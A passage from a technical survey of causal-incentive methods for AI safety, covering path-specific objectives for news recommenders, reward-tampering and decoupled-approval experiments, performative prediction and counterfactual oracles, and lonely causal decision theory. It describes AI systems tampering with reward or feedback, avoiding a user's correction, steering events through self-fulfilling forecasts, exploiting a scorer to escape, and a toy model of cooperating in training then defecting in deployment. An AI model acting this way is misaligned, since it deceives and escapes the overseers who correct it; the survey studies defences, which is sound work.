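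To score a candidate action $a$, we need a default action $\bar a$ and two imagined histories. In one, the agent takes the default action and we record how the delicate state develops. In the other, the agent takes $a$ and then follows the policy $\pi$ that it expects to use later, but wherever something depends on the delicate state, we substitute the recorded value. The score is the total reward in this second history:

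$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

Here $Z_{\bar a}$ is the recorded delicate state, and $\varepsilon$ is all the chance events, which are the same in both histories. An ordinary agent would maximize $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon)$, in which the delicate state develops as it would under $a$. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the substituted values the "natural" distribution of $Z$.

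On a causal diagram, the substitution deletes every arrow into the delicate state $Z$ from the agent's current and later actions or from the robust state. If the arrows from the robust state remained, a recommender might, for example, change readers' opinions by changing how often they visit. With these arrows deleted, no directed path leads from the action to $Z$, so by the theorem on causal diagrams the agent can have no incentive to control $Z$. The arrows out of $Z$ remain, so the recommender still takes readers' opinions into account when it chooses stories.

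### Filling in the natural distribution

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed.

- **Policy baseline.** Choose a policy that seems trustworthy, such as recommending stories at random, and simulate what readers' opinions would do under it.
- **State baseline.** Write down a rule for how opinions usually change, without specifying a policy that would produce the change.
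- **Fixed state.** Hold opinions at their current values.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the readers. The fixed state requires only a record of current opinions, and works well if those opinions wouldn't have changed much anyway. The substituted values must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. A poor estimate makes the agent plan for readers unlike the real ones, but it doesn't bring the incentive back. An agent with a poor estimate is much like Taylor's AI that never looks at its button.

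We generally can't determine the correct score from experiments alone when effects last more than one step. Suppose half of all readers would finish story A if shown it, and half would finish story B if shown it. Finishing a story changes a reader's opinion, and she clicks on tomorrow's follow-up only if she finished today's story and holds the changed opinion. To score A with B as the default, we need the proportion of readers who would finish A and whose opinions would have changed under B. These are the readers who would finish whichever story they were shown. They make up half the readership if both stories appeal to the same people, and none of it if the stories appeal to opposite halves. Each reader sees only one story today, so both cases produce the same data.

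The problem in this example is that finishing the story affects clicks by two routes, and the objective counts only one of them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cite a general theorem on this by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. A simulator avoids the problem because it can run both stories with the same random numbers. Outside a simulator, designers need to assume something about how the two hypothetical cases are related. Assuming independence would give an answer of one quarter here, but the data could not confirm that assumption.

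### A person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into a river, which gives no reward but opens the short route.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. An agent with a fixed-state baseline evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging achieves nothing in that evaluation, so the agent goes the long way for a reward of 1. A reward function that also subtracted 11 for barging would score the ordinary agent's behavior at −1 and the restricted agent's at 1. In a world this simple we could use that reward function instead, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write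 one.

The experiment also includes a clumsy agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random on each step. When it barges by accident, the person is actually in the river, so the agent takes the short way and collects the reward of 10. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 with the barging penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard this flexibility as desirable, because refusing the short way after an accident would lose reward without undoing the harm.

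That seems right, but the objective gives the agent no reason to guard against slips, or to pull the person out if it could. The clumsy agent also collects more reward than the careful one, so selecting agents by the reward they actually received would favor clumsiness.

### Readers whose tastes change

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a more realistic test on a simulated news site. At each step a reader arrives, a recommender picks a type of article, and the reader clicks or doesn't. Readers become more interested in the topics the site shows them, and they visit more often if they like what they see and less often if they don't. Some drift is therefore certain, and the experiment tests whether a learning method increases it.

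Krueger and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict each click as it came. They ran 20 trials this way and another 20 that added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst recommenders in a group with copies of the best. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

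The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%. Below that, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity. If so, a test on weak recommenders would have made population-based training look harmless. However, the comparison can't fully separate skill from drift, because readers with narrower interests are also easier to predict.

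Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the same environment with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article, and ran each experiment with 100 random seeds. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. They applied the restricted objective to the score that population-based training uses to pick the best recommenders. This score replaced readers' actual interests with substitutes taken from their starting interests, a simulation of random recommendations, or a rule that made each reader's favorite topic slightly more attractive at every step.

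All three versions reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, and simulating random recommendations reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, an alternative from Krueger and colleagues that rotates recommenders among separate groups of readers, ended with more drift.

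But the restricted objective only slowed the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because these readers come to like anything they see. A more accurate recommender causes more because it shows each reader the same topic more often. So better prediction pushes readers in the direction a manipulative recommender would have chosen, even if the recommender isn't rewarded for it.

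### When the delicate state is the feedback

Several older safety methods are special cases of the path-specific objective. *Agent Incentives* proposes learning a model of readers' preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks the frozen model predicts. This is a fixed-state baseline. The recommender still has an incentive to find stories that readers would like, because those stories raise predicted clicks.

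The same substitution can protect the program that computes an agent's reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze agents that use their current reward function to judge all future states. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at time $t$ and $S_t$ is the state of the world, the agent at time $k$ maximizes

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

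so it gains nothing directly by installing a more generous reward function later.

It might still gain something indirectly. In one example, an agent moves around a grid of rocks and diamonds. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits, but the agent can also change the rewards itself. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent avoids the user if it judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that, once corrected, it would stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current goals will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the reward function and the agent collects diamonds.

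Designers therefore have to cut both the direct route from the reward function to the reward and the route that runs through the agent's own later choices. They also need the reward function to have no other effects on the world. If people can read the reward function and will cooperate only with agents that have certain goals, the agent may have a reason to change its goals to win their help.

Decoupled approval deals with feedback from a person. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start with a supervisor who approves or disapproves of individual actions, taking long-term consequences into account. The agent tries to maximize approval at each step without planning ahead, but it may still take an action that corrupts the record of the supervisor's approval of that action.

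To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. It learns only from the answer about $k$. Suppose that tampering adds some amount $c_{s'}$ to the recorded approval, where $s'$ is the state that $a$ leads to, and that this amount is the same whichever action the agent asked about. Writing $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in state $s$, and $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ for the change in parameters that makes $k$ more likely, the average update is

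$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The tampering term drops out because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$, and $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ averages to zero. Tampering therefore doesn't make any action more likely on average. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt interpret this as a policy baseline in which the default action is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

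Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distances between pairs of movable blocks represent the recorded feedback, so an agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
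|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard ways to train an agent from rewards. Most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time, before any decoupling. Agents trained this way would throw a block if they came across one, but they didn't go looking for blocks. Decoupling cut tampering by a further half or more. With policy gradients, it reduced the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so the remaining 6% is probably mostly accidental. The detector failed because the agent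 learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

These results are averages over only two random seeds, and a neural network trained on the true rewards was used in place of a human supervisor. The proof also fails if an action raises approval of that action in particular. For example, an assistant that flatters its user may make the user think better of flattery than of the alternatives. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect the method might still work if such actions are rare enough at each step.

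*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem on causal diagrams to another approval method, which rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it. The agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval. Removing the causal channels through the future therefore leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer, which decoupling is meant to remove.

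### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to change something may change it anyway. Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of angry stories and 55% of calm ones, and that seeing a single angry story would make her click on 90% of angry stories the next day. Over two days, at one story a day, angry stories would get an expected 1.4 clicks and calm ones 1.1, so an ordinary recommender shows her angry stories. A recommender that calculates as if her tastes were fixed counts only 1.0 expected clicks for angry stories, so it shows her calm ones. But if she clicked on only 45% of calm stories, they would get 0.9 expected clicks, and even the restricted recommender would show her angry stories, changing her tastes just as the ordinary one would.

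Armstrong and Gorman objected to the incentive test itself in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). They argued that an agent may act exactly as if it were manipulating a variable if that variable is correlated with its goal. In the comments, the researchers behind the test agreed that the absence of an incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. The readers in the news simulation are unstable by design, so the experiment can't show whether real readers are unstable.

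Showing that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one bad example. Anything an agent can manipulate will change harmfully under some sequence of actions, so the most we can show is that the agent is unlikely to find such a sequence by accident while pursuing something else. That likelihood depends on what else the agent pursues and how well, so evidence from a weak recommender may not apply to a strong one, which will concentrate much more heavily on whatever gets clicks. Designers must also draw the right causal diagram, measure things like beliefs well enough to substitute for them, and decide which parts of the world to treat as delicate.

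Later work makes the distinction between incentives and side effects more precise but doesn't solve the problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path therefore rules out intention in that paper's sense. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader, more cautious definition of an incentive to influence people, which includes influence that the incentive test would treat as an accidental side effect. By that definition, the restricted recommender that chooses angry stories could still have an incentive to change its reader, so removing the path to its utility would not be enough to rule out such an incentive.

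One could penalize the recommender for any change in readers' tastes. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is often worse than giving it no incentive, because good arguments and evidence also change people's preferences, and the penalty would give the recommender an incentive to prevent those changes.

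## Predictors that ignore the effects of their own predictions

A forecast can change what it forecasts. A bank may fail because a newspaper predicted that it would, and a prediction of an epidemic may prompt the measures that prevent it. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, which leads people to change their finances in ways that make the scores less reliable. When software is scored on its forecasts, a causal path runs from each forecast, through people's reactions, to the event that determines the software's score. A predictor that uses every path to a better score may therefore choose forecasts partly for their effects.

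Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine of this kind. Its makers want only accurate forecasts and give it no goals in the world. But some announcements make events easier to predict than others do, so a machine that picks the best-scoring announcement has an incentive to steer events anyway.

### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose the machine forecasts whether a new restaurant will survive its first year, and diners and lenders pay attention. If it announces a survival probability of $p$, the restaurant's actual chance becomes $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$. The machine's loss is the squared error, which is the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and failure as 0. Its expected loss is

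$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2$$

This is lowest at the two extremes, so a full optimizer announces either that the restaurant will certainly fail or that it will certainly survive, though neither announcement is accurate.

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Inaccuracy, $(f(p)-p)^2$ | Unpredictability, $f(p)(1-f(p))$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
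| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate announcement, 0.5, has the highest expected loss. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains such cases by splitting squared error into the two parts in the table. Usually a forecaster can't affect how unpredictable an event is, so it can reduce its loss only by being more accurate. Here the machine can also reduce its loss by making a less accurate announcement that makes the restaurant more predictable.

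A small change in the curve would also break the tie between the extremes. If the curve were $0.21 + 0.6p$, the penalty would be 0.21 for announcing failure and 0.19 for announcing survival, so the machine would always announce survival. A one-percentage-point difference in the restaurant's prospects would decide whether its actual chance of survival was about 20% or about 80%.

### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

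A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score whenever forecasts don't affect events. Squared error is one such rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson asked whether any strictly proper rule still rewards honesty when forecasts do affect events. They first posted their answer as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, where a fixed point is a self-consistent forecast, $f(p) = p$. The full version is Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

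For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the expected score improves as $p$ rises at the rate

$$2\,(f(p) - p) \;+\; (2p-1)\,f'(p)$$

The first term pulls the forecast toward accuracy. The second pulls it toward certainty, and this pull is stronger when the forecast has more influence on the event. If the machine currently forecasts 0.6 for the restaurant, the first term is −0.08 and the second is +0.12, so a full optimizer raises its forecast even though 0.6 is already too high.

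At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, so that forecast can be the best one only if the second term is zero too. This requires a forecast of exactly 0.5 or a response curve that is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the response curve is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability gets the best score. Weak influence doesn't remove the problem, but it limits the error. For yes-or-no events under squared error, the best-scoring forecast misses the resulting probability by at most half the steepest slope of the curve. For the restaurant, that allows an error of up to 0.3, and the actual error is 0.2.

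Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for better scoring rules. For yes-or-no events, if designers know how steep the response curve can be, they can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the stakes then vary exponentially across the range of forecasts. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

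### Ignoring the reaction

A stop-gradient removes the second term. The learner treats the event's probability as fixed and moves its forecast toward it, even though changing the forecast also changes the probability. If the restaurant forecaster starts at 0 and always announces the probability that its last announcement produced, its next forecasts are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and they approach 0.5. Its loss approaches 0.25, whereas staying at 0 would have kept it at 0.2.

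Ordinary training on observed outcomes already works this way, as Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The training procedure evaluates how a different forecast would have scored against the observed outcome, without considering how that forecast might have changed the outcome. They show that such a learner can settle only on self-consistent forecasts, and that it will settle on one if the slope of the response curve there is below 1, the learner starts close enough, and its steps are small enough.

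The restaurant has only one self-consistent forecast, but other curves have several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. If it announces probability $p$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The slopes there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so 0.1 and 0.9 attract a stop-gradient learner and 0.6 repels it. A learner that starts at 0.59 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.61 drifts up to 0.9. Both end with accurate forecasts and the same squared error, but the chance of a bank run is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. The starting point determines the outcome, not the stop-gradient, and whoever set the starting point may not have considered its effect on the bank.

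A full optimizer would be worse for the bank. It would announce that a run was certain, which would make the actual probability 94.6%. Its expected loss would then be 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either stable forecast. Treutlein and Hudson therefore prefer the stop-gradient, since accurate forecasts are more useful and an arbitrary choice is safer than one optimized for the wrong goal. They would still rather have predictors that forecast only things the predictors can't influence.

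Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2024), a set of notes on a talk by Rubi Hudson, describes a patient who has a 10% chance of dying with extra care and a 90% chance without it. The hospital gives extra care if the forecast risk of death is above 70%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because it is as close to 90% as the predictor can get without triggering extra care. A stop-gradient learner taking small steps would make forecasts that hover around 70%, rising whenever patients went without extra care and falling whenever they received it. The increases and decreases balance if a quarter of such patients receive extra care.

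### How the limit can fail

Some training methods don't have this stop-gradient. When applied to forecasting, policy gradients and Q-learning try different forecasts and compare the resulting scores, which reflect any reactions to the forecasts. They therefore favor the forecasts that a full optimizer would choose. A search over training settings that keeps the system with the best cumulative score also favors these forecasts, for the same reason that population-based training increased drift on the simulated news site.

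Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model may learn to search internally over possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. It may also generalize badly from historical data. Forecasts can't change the past, so tests on historical data can't distinguish a full optimizer from a stop-gradient learner.

Preventing a predictor from modeling itself is also not enough. The predictor might infer that some unknown forecaster is nearly always right, work out what that forecaster would output, and output the same thing. If that forecaster is the predictor itself, it is again choosing among self-fulfilling prophecies.

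### An answer that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle design hides some of the AI's answers so that people can't react to them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this design under the worst-case assumptions that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it.

1. People ask about something they will be able to measure, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle writes down an answer.
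2. A chance event determines whether the system erases the answer. Usually it doesn't. The system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.
3. Occasionally the system does erase the answer, and nobody ever reads it. An automated scorer waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the answer, $S$ a proper scoring rule and $E$ the erasure. The variable $I_E$ is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward and the best answer are then

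$$R = I_E\, S(F, o), \qquad o^* = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads its answer. When it gets a reward, nobody has seen the answer, so the answer can't have affected $F$ through a reader. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules therefore applies again.

However, the oracle's answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. If the restaurant would have a 30% chance with no announcement, the oracle answers 0.3, and publishing that answer raises the chance to 38%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published ones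 did not. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle forecasts 6 and the company earns 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, so a stop-gradient learner trained on published forecasts would have pushed the profit much higher.

This gap is useful for warnings, because people who ask about a coming disaster want to know what would happen if nobody acted, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. Users then never have to leave a real answer unread, but the oracle must correctly predict a situation that they never create.

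The original design also limits people to questions whose answers an automated system can score without human judgment. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the system erases the answer before they see it, they must still test the treatment. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about a hundred questions for each piece of feedback.

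People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could foresee that they would read the second one's answer, and it would then be forecasting a world influenced by that answer. Oracles in different episodes might also trade with one another.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list that they consider safe. This makes a persuasive message much harder to send, but the oracle can still choose a self-fulfilling answer if the list contains one, such as a stock that will rise because the oracle named it.

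### Tampering with the scorer

The counterfactual design assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer. Erasure hides the answer from people, but the scoring computer still has to read it, and these are the only cases in which the oracle can get a reward. Wei Dai's objection to Demski, that a capable learner might overwrite its recorded error, began as a worry Alex Turner raised about counterfactual oracles. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Dai describes an answer that takes over the computer processing it by exploiting a flaw in the code or hardware.

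Hubinger doubted that training would produce such an intricate goal, but a simpler goal would sometimes score worse, so enough training on varied questions might eventually replace the simpler one. Another commenter thought the goal could also change after training. An AI that really aimed for accurate answers might learn that they always match a certain number in memory, and start pursuing that number instead.

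Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiments don't test any of this, because their small network could only output a profit forecast. Requiring answers in a very restricted format, such as a two-digit number, would leave little room for an exploit. But it would also give up one of the design's main attractions, that answers can be as long and detailed as people like.

### Forecasts for each possible response

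When people act on a forecast, the predictor can instead forecast what would happen under each possible action. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified epidemic in which officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of high case numbers is above 50%. Cases always stay low with distancing and always soar without it, so any single forecast is wrong. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' choice and nothing else affects both that choice and the outcome.

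Conditional forecasts give a predictor a new way to steer decisions, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B succeeds 25% of the time, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. With accurate forecasts, she chooses A, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.25. If the predictor instead forecasts 20% for A and 25% for B, she chooses B, the expected error falls to about 0.19, and the false forecast for A is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

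One of their remedies is to score only the inaccuracy and leave out the unpredictability. If $n$ similar events follow the same forecast $p$, and a fraction $\hat p$ of them happen, the loss is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for chance variation in $\hat p$, so on average the loss equals $(f(p)-p)^2$. Under this rule, even a full optimizer would announce 0.5 for the restaurant. The rule requires at least two comparable events for each action taken, so it can't be used for one-off questions. All three self-consistent forecasts of the bank run have a loss of zero, so the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor announces either. A predictor unsure of the response curve would still have a reason to favor announcements whose effects it understands well, since it expects smaller errors from them.

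### Predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to have several predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its accuracy on the chosen action minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. An action that makes the outcome easier or harder to predict changes every predictor's accuracy equally, so the effect on their scores cancels out.

Suppose two predictors both give action A a 20% chance of success, so the decision-maker chooses B. Each predictor scores zero. If one switches to its honest forecast of 50%, and the decision-maker goes by the more favorable forecast for each action, she chooses A. The honest predictor then has an expected error of 0.25 and its rival 0.34, so the honest one scores 0.09 on average. Because switching improves its score, both predicting 20% is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the predictors are honest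 about the best action and the decision-maker takes it. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so designers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

The proof needs at least two predictors, all of which know the true probabilities. If one predictor knows more than its rival about an action, it could still gain by steering the decision-maker toward that action. The actions must also be specific enough. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the predictor is still free to influence which dish he orders. Under the basic rule, predictors have no incentive either to lie or to be accurate about actions that nobody takes.

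Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training the predictors through their effect on the decision. Without competition, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient, since the two produce nearly the same training signal. When predictors had already learned to manipulate, competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than a stop-gradient. These are small simulations, and Hudson acknowledges that a model might learn to stop manipulating only in situations like those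 in training, though he thinks that would be an unnatural thing for it to learn.

### Choosing the forecast outside the predictor

None of these methods picks the better of two self-consistent forecasts for the bank. A recent proposal leaves that choice to separate software. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probabilities of answers without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never adjust or select it according to what its published forecasts cause.

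The predictor may still reason about those effects. People can ask it how likely a bank run would be if they published a forecast of 10%, then 60%, then 90%, and its answers show how the probability of a run depends on the published forecast. Ordinary code then looks for self-consistent forecasts, meaning ones that would still be accurate once published, and chooses among them by written criteria, such as the least expected harm. If there are none, it can choose a forecast that comes close. The published forecast may still steer events, but people can inspect the rule used to choose it.

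This depends on the predictor answering each question honestly. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss, before training favors some over others. The other is how much training could increase that share. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because causing serious harm would take a coordinated pattern of errors across many questions, and that nothing in training favors such a pattern if consequences are never rewarded. The bound is a theorem, but the claim that both numbers are small rests on argument, and nobody has yet built a system to this design. The bound covers only a single predictor, and they leave open whether it would remain safe when interacting with others like it.

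## Agents that disregard their influence on other agents

A forecaster that ignores how people will react to its forecast disregards one kind of influence on other agents. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes an agent that disregards all such influence by using "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). Like ordinary causal decision theory, LCDT picks the action with the best causal consequences, but it first removes from the calculation every effect the action would have on other agents' decisions or on the agent's own later decisions.

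Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception, but they thought it was too hard to define exactly and too hard to catch in an AI smarter than its overseers. They looked instead for a simpler rule that would exclude deception along with some harmless behavior. A short time horizon is one candidate, but nobody knows how to make it short enough to prevent deception and still long enough for the agent to do much. LCDT is another candidate, and it doesn't use a time horizon.

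### Cutting the last link

LCDT needs a causal diagram with some nodes labeled as decisions. The agent finds every path from its own decision to another decision and deletes the last arrow on each. Suppose it could email a bank manager about a loan. The email would pass through a server, arrive in her inbox and perhaps affect whether she approves the loan. The agent still counts its effects on the server and the inbox, and deletes only the arrow from the inbox to her decision. In its calculation, she therefore decides the same way whether or not the email arrives.

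Her decision now lacks one of its causes, and the agent fills the gap with a fixed prior over its own actions, $\pi_0$. If $P(H \mid d)$ is the real probability that she makes decision $H$ after the agent does $d$, then the agent uses the average

$$\tilde P(H) = \sum_{d} \pi_0(d)\, P(H \mid d)$$

for every action it considers. If she would approve 80% of loans after an email and 40% otherwise, and the prior gives even odds to sending one, the agent puts the chance of approval at 60% whatever it does.

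The prior often cancels out when the agent compares its options, but it matters when the agent can directly affect an outcome that other agents also affect. For example, the restaurant forecaster's score depends both on what it announces and on what diners and lenders then decide. The restaurant's real chance of survival is $0.2 + 0.6p$ after an announcement of $p$. If the forecaster uses LCDT and its prior over its own announcements averages 0.3, it treats the chance as fixed at 0.38 and announces 0.38, and the real chance becomes about 0.43. The forecaster has no incentive to exaggerate, but it is accurate only if its prior averages 0.5. If designers kept resetting the prior to the latest announcement, the forecasts would approach 0.5, as a stop-gradient learner's do.

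*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists LCDT as a possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun (2026), in *Recursive forecasting*, still considers it an option for systems that make long-range forecasts, but warns that such models have their own problems and would need some modification.

An LCDT agent lacks the usual reason to lie to someone, which is to change what they do, because it gives no weight to changes in anyone's behavior. In the cut diagram, no directed path runs from its decision through another decision to its utility, so by the theorem on causal diagrams it can have no incentive to control other decisions. It also has no reason to behave well now so that a later version of itself can misbehave, because in the cut diagram the later version's choices don't depend on its present choice.

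The agent is also indifferent to modifying itself. Rewriting its own code would help it only by changing its later decisions, and it disregards its influence on those decisions. Shimi and Hubinger expect an indifferent agent to take the option that requires the least effort, which is to do nothing.

An LCDT agent cuts the causal arrows from its decision to other agents only while it is choosing, so it can still learn how people respond to it. One commenter thought that an agent clever enough to build a causal model would notice the missing arrows and restore them. Hubinger replied that an LCDT agent may know that the arrows exist. To abandon LCDT, it would have to choose to do so, and under LCDT's rules that choice would achieve nothing.

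### Three test problems

Shimi and Hubinger tested LCDT on small decision problems. These are pencil-and-paper exercises about an agent's internal utility, not experiments on trained systems.

In plain imitation, a person takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent gets 1 point for making the same choice. The agent should always pick the more likely action. Its choice doesn't affect the person's, so LCDT has no causal link to cut, and LCDT and CDT both choose correctly. The problem tests whether a decision theory is too restricted to imitate.

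Iterated imitation rewards an agent for failing early on purpose. Suppose there are ten rounds. In each of the first nine, the agent knows what the person will do and gets 1 point for matching. In the tenth, a match is worth 100 points. If the agent got all nine earlier rounds wrong, the person copies its tenth action, so a match is certain. Otherwise the person chooses at random between two actions. An agent that copies faithfully can expect $9 + 50 = 59$ points, whereas one that deliberately gets the first nine rounds wrong is sure of 100. A CDT agent that plans ahead therefore fails the first nine rounds. An LCDT agent assumes its early choices have no effect on the person's last one, so it takes the point in each of the first nine rounds and can expect a total of 59.

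The third problem is a model of deceptive alignment. An agent goes through training and then deployment, but it can't tell which stage it is in and doesn't remember earlier decision points. At each point it either cooperates or defects. If it defects in training, an overseer catches it, so it gets a payoff of 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates in training, it gets nothing and continues. Defecting in deployment gives 4, and cooperating at the last deployment point gives 0.

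Take one training point followed by one deployment point. The agent can't tell them apart, so it has to defect with the same probability $q$ at both. Its expected utility is

$$V(q) = q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\,q \cdot 4 = 5q - 4q^2$$

This is highest at $q = 5/8$, where it equals 25/16, or about 1.56. Always defecting gives only 1, because the run ends in training, and always cooperating gives 0. So the best policy fixed in advance cooperates three times in eight, and about 23% of runs end with an agent that behaved in training and defected in deployment. The best policy defects less often when deployment is longer. With two deployment points, it defects half the time and is worth 2.

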